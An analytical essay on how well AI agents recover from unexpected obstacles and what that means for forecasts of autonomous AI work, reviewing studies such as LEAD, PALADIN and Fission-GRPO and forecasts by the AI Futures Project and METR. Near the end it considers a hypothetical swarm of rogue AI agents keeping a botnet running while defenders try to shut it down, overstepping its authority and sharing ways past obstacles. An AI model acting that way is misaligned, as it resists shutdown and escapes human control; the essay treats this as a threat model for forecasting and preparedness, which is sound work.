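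Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar pattern, such as an agent repeating a mistake, in recorded agent failures. They estimate that it appeared in about 20% of failures on research questions, 33% on online shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks. These estimates depend on how they interpreted other people's labels. Agents can also repeat a mistake because they have misdiagnosed the problem, so the pattern doesn't show that earlier errors caused the later ones.

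### When a few steps cause most failures

The illustrative model spreads risk evenly over a task, but nearly all of it may fall on a few steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) studied a puzzle in which an AI model has to swap two rows of coloured pieces. The researchers gave the model the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, in separate calls that contained only the current board. This keeps the model from getting lost in a long history but removes any chance of recovery, because if one call returns a wrong board, the next call starts from that board as if it were correct.

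Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck". OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but on larger boards it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. On the hardest, it usually left out one piece from a long row of identical ones. Taking a majority vote over several attempts didn't help with these moves, because most attempts contained the same mistake.

The proposed solution, LEAD, is used when several attempts at a move give different results. It has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current board and the previous one, then takes a vote. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

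| Pieces on each side | Moves needed | One move at a time, with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

With LEAD, the model did better on the 195-move puzzle than on the 168-move one, which suggests that a few hard moves mattered more than the number of moves. But LEAD used almost five times as many tokens as voting on the largest of these puzzles. Different models also had trouble with different moves, so a second model might complete a step that the first always fails.

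*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports a similar benefit from looking ahead. In environments with fixed rules and no random events, agents that chose one step at a time rarely succeeded after an early mistake, while agents that compared possible futures recovered wherever the first mistake occurred.

Neither study involves an interface surprise, and an agent can't look ahead to a locked folder it has no reason to expect. But surprises may resemble the hard moves in that an agent may fail on the same kind every time. If repeated runs with the same surprise confirm this, rerunning the agent after a failure is unlikely to help.

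## Why recovery matters for forecasts of autonomous work

Many forecasts of how much work AI will soon do without people start from agents' results on test tasks. A critic who thinks that agents recover poorly could object to them as follows:

1. The forecasts extrapolate agents' success on test tasks.
2. Those tasks contain fewer surprises than real work.
3. Recovery does not improve in step with success on ordinary tasks.
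4. The forecasts therefore probably predict autonomous work too early.

### How the AI Futures Project makes its forecasts

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The original version extended METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon the forecasters guessed an Automated Coder would need. It also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI speeding up AI research, and each doubling of the horizon taking less time than the last.

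The forecast depends heavily on whether successive doublings get faster or slower. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours now and an Automated Coder needs 2,000 hours, about a working year. That is seven doublings. At four months per doubling (the pace in 2025 was slightly faster), agents would reach that horizon in 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they would need 21 months, and if each takes 10% more, 38 months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this one setting can move the model's date from 2028 to 2049.

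Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) add in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August they therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they trust most, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, estimated that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

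The group has quickly moved its forecasts earlier. When the model came out, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that date to mid-2028, and the August update moved it to November 2027. Between December and August, Lifland's date moved from mid-2032 to January 2030.

In the latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027. Such a system could replace a company's human researchers as well as its coders. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason is a METR report estimating that Anthropic is making progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculate that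 AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months.

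Recovery affects several of the inputs that these updates describe, although it is not one of them. An agent that gets stuck fails its test task, which shortens the time horizon. It also wastes an engineer's time, which lowers uplift, and a customer who has to keep rescuing it may stop paying.

### Do forecasts still depend on test tasks?

Some forecasts extrapolate the trend in time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, extends the trend from 2025 and arrives at AI with broadly human-level abilities in 2028 or 2029, though its author expects the trend to slow. The AI Futures Project's main methods no longer rely on time horizons and instead use uplift and revenue, which come from real work. Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, considers whether poor judgement and alignment could hold back an Automated Coder. He replies that the uplift trend should already include those problems,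 since they have reduced uplift so far. The same reasoning applies to poor recovery, which should also have reduced uplift.

Engineers' reports of uplift are less useful as evidence near the end of the trend, because the engineers are on hand to rescue the agent and an Automated Coder has no engineers. METR's simpler model, which has 8 settings to the AI Futures Model's 33 and uses no time horizons, assumes that people do whatever AI can't. If AI automates a share f of the work almost instantly, labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 100 at 99% automation. If people also spend 2% of the original working time rescuing agents, the factor falls to 1/0.03, or about 33. The model's forecast of 99% automation in 2032 dates from February 2026, before the evidence that changed the November forecast.

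### Does real work contain more surprises?

Recovery probably matters for forecasts of autonomous work. METR restarts runs when its own infrastructure fails, and its environments seldom change unless the agent changes them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that agents' time horizons are two to three times shorter on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's suite.

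Surprises may explain only part of that difference, because real tasks also have vaguer goals and demand more knowledge of a company's code. Real work can also be easier. Redwood Research estimates that the horizon on software tasks that can be verified easily and with few resources is around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. On such tasks, the agent can find out straight away when something has gone wrong, which should make recovery easier.

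If agents' time horizon on real work stays three times shorter than on tests, and horizons double every four months, agents will reach any given horizon on real work about six months later than on tests. That delay is small compared with the shift of about two years in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecast dates between December and August. Recovery would change a forecast by years only if the gap between tests and real work grew, and Redwood Research sees no sign that the gap on companies' internal tasks is growing rapidly.

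### Does recovery lag behind?

The gap would grow if agents got better at everything except recovery. The table shows an agent that recovers from half of all surprises, which occur once every 10 hours at work and once every 100 hours on tests. Its risk of failing for any other reason is 5% per hour in the first case and 0.5% in the second. In each case, all the risks are constant, as in the earlier model of arrivals and recoveries.

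| | Horizon on tests | Horizon at work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 13 hours | 7 hours | 1.8 |
| Other failures fall tenfold, recovery stays at 50% | 69 hours | 13 hours | 5.5 |
| Other failures fall tenfold, recovery rises to 95% | 126 hours | 69 hours | 1.8 |

In the second row, the forecaster sees the test horizon grow more than fivefold, while the horizon at work less than doubles.

It is unclear whether real agents follow the second row or the third. In the AGNI experiments, success on ordinary tasks poorly predicted which agents coped best with surprises, and training a small model on ordinary tasks did not make it more resilient. Both findings support the third premise. But in ToolMaze, the proportion of successes that models lost to faults did not consistently rise or fall with model size, which suggests a steady gap. METR's older results also suggest a steady gap, since success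 rose about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones, although few of those tasks involved a changing environment.

The third premise is therefore right that forecasters can't infer recovery from ordinary success. This doesn't imply that recovery is improving more slowly than ordinary success, and no one has yet compared their rates of improvement over several generations of leading models under equal conditions.

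### Can training improve recovery?

If recovery does lag, AI companies can train for it. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) inserted faults into recorded runs and had GPT-5 write continuations in which the agent dealt with them. It then trained four models on more than 50,000 of these runs. When a tool fails, the system also looks up the most similar of about 55 example failures and follows the response recommended for it.

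| Model | Recovery rate, untrained | Recovery rate with PALADIN | Without the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 89.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 94.7% | 73.3% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 96.1% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 79.8% | 48.6% |

The last column is the better guide to what the models learned, because the examples explain how to recover from problems. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the runs, so some of the gain may come from matching the kind of response GPT-5 scores highly. The tasks were very short, as Gemma's efficiency scores imply an average of about two steps per task before training and three afterwards. The system's valid responses include ending the task, so a recovery doesn't always mean that the agent completed it.

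One comparison in the study is directly relevant to the third premise. Models trained only on successful runs usually completed more tasks, but their recovery rates did not always rise as much. For Qwen, task success rose by 23 points and recovery fell by 4. For Gemma, task success rose by 34 points and recovery by 9. For Llama, both rose by nearly 30 points.

In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a model learn from its own mistakes. When the model makes a bad tool call during training, another model writes a realistic error message that doesn't reveal the answer. The first model then makes several attempts to continue from that point, and training reinforces the better ones. Because the errors come from the current model, they don't become outdated as it improves, as a fixed set of recorded errors would.

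On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, the method raised Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy from 42.75% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 46.75%. The model's recovery rate, the share of runs with at least one error that still succeeded, rose by 5.7 points. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because ordinary training with the same number of updates reached only 41.75%. The quality of the error messages did matter, since accuracy was 44% when every error produced the same generic message.

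The gain is much smaller than PALADIN's, but the comparison was stricter because the baseline had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the errors were the model's own faulty calls, so the result is weak evidence of how well models recover when their environment changes. Zhang and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, recovered more than 50% of the time on this benchmark, while Qwen3-8B recovered around 20% of the time before training.

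AGNI's own training experiment is closer to the problem. In it, practice on changed environments more than doubled a small model's success with surprises. All three studies show that deliberate training can improve recovery, so a forecaster should not treat today's weakness as permanent. But the studies used small models and don't show that leading models will soon cope with a surprise ten hours into a task.

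### Removing the surprises instead

A company can also make its agents' surroundings more predictable by keeping documentation up to date, having the harness check results, freezing software versions and giving agents someone to ask. This worked well in several of the experiments with faulty tools, but it is limited because engineers mostly remove the surprises they know about.

Splitting long projects may help as well. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by a METR researcher, argues that most projects that would take one person many months are collections of shorter tasks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage others, and together they might complete projects of almost any size. The researcher doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a project well takes a broad understanding of it. Splitting a project limits how much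 work one surprise can spoil, but it also means that an agent that finds, say, a changed database has to tell the others before they build on the old version.

People also fail when surprised. About half of the human attempts at METR's longer tasks failed, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with the task. An employer choosing between an agent and a person only needs the agent to recover about as well as the person would.

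### Have forecasts been too early?

Recent forecasts have more often underestimated the pace of AI progress than overestimated it. In January 2026, the Planned Obsolescence post predicted that the best agents would reach a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. After METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours in February (corrected to about 12 in March), the post's author raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

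*AI 2027* was an exception, but may no longer be one. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75%. But by November the AI Futures Project calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

This record is a good reason not to add a delay to every forecast on principle. It is weaker evidence about unattended work, because agents can improve quickly on tests and still be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks in at least one of six attempts, but only four in all six. The acceleration at Anthropic is harder for the critic to dismiss because it comes from real research, but people were supervising that research.

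### Three kinds of forecast

How much recovery matters depends on what the forecaster is predicting.

In supervised work, a person can rescue a stuck agent, so poor recovery adds time but rarely ruins the task. Suppose an agent takes on 20 tasks that would each take a person four hours, and it gets stuck on five. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each task and half an hour to fix each stuck one, they spend 7.5 hours in total. If they have to redo the five tasks from scratch, they spend 25 hours. Either way, the agent saves most of the 80 hours the person would have needed to do all the tasks alone.

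Halving the number of times people must intervene to rescue an agent may not halve the time they spend on rescues. METR expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. Checking an agent's work can be a bigger limit than rescuing it. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study in which human review absorbed the time that coding agents saved. Perfect recovery would not remove that bottleneck unless people also trusted the agent enough to check its work less.

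Unattended commercial work can require high reliability. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. If one run in ten includes a surprise, an agent that never fails for any other reason must recover from 80% of them to reach 98%. If half the runs include one, it must recover from 96%. An employer who makes surprises rarer can therefore use an agent that recovers from them less reliably.

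The required level is lower where mistakes are easy to spot and undo. A comment on *METR Time Horizons* contrasts software engineering, where backups make many errors reversible, with military operations, where they are not. The critic's argument is strongest for unattended work that is hard to check and in which mistakes have serious consequences.

Some forecasts concern dangerous autonomy, in which AI keeps itself running while people try to stop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because of such risks. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers.

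Such a swarm would need to recover constantly, because defenders would shut down its servers, change passwords and adapt to its tactics. Poor recovery is therefore a reason to expect this danger later, but relying on it is risky because a swarm can tolerate far more failures than a business can. If 500 copies each have an independent 1% chance of getting past an obstacle, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. That chance would be lower if the copies tended to make the same mistakes, though one that got through could tell the rest how.

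A test of legitimate recovery would also underestimate this ability, because it penalises an agent for overstepping its authority, which is what would keep a rogue agent running. For this forecast, the tester should count every obstacle the agent gets past, by any means. The results of PALADIN and AGNI also call for caution, because a model that recovers poorly today might do much better after a small amount of further training.

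The two possible errors also do unequal harm. Overestimating recovery may cause companies to take precautions earlier than necessary, while underestimating it may leave defenders unprepared for a swarm they can't shut down. If the damage would cost 50 times as much as the precautions that prevent it, the precautions are worthwhile whenever the chance of that damage exceeds 2%.

### What a forecaster would want measured

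The most useful measurement would be recovery over successive model releases. Testers could run each new model and several older ones in the same harness, on the same unchanged and changed versions of each task, and plot one time horizon for the unchanged tasks and another for the changed ones. If both horizons double at the same rate, surprises delay autonomous work by a fixed number of months. If the horizon on changed tasks grows more slowly, the delay gets longer every year. Testers would need fresh surprises regularly, in case newer models had trained on the old ones, and they should run the older models on the new surprises too.

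Forecasters also need to know how often surprises occur in real work. METR suggests using records of realistic agent sessions to estimate how much work AI can automate, with one judge rating success and another rating difficulty. A third judge could count the surprises that made the agent's plan unworkable, including those it recovered from. If a surprise occurs once every 20 hours, estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 100 surprises, or 2,000 hours of recorded work. Silent failures would need a separate check of the results, since both the agent and a judge reading the record may miss them.

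Skilled people should also attempt the changed tasks, with the same tools and the same chance to ask for help as the agent. Suppose the agent's success rate falls to 60% of its usual level when the environment changes. If people keep 95% of theirs, the gap is a good reason to expect employers to keep using people for longer. If people also keep only 60%, the changed tasks are harder for everyone, and the agent's losses are no reason to forecast a later date for autonomous work.
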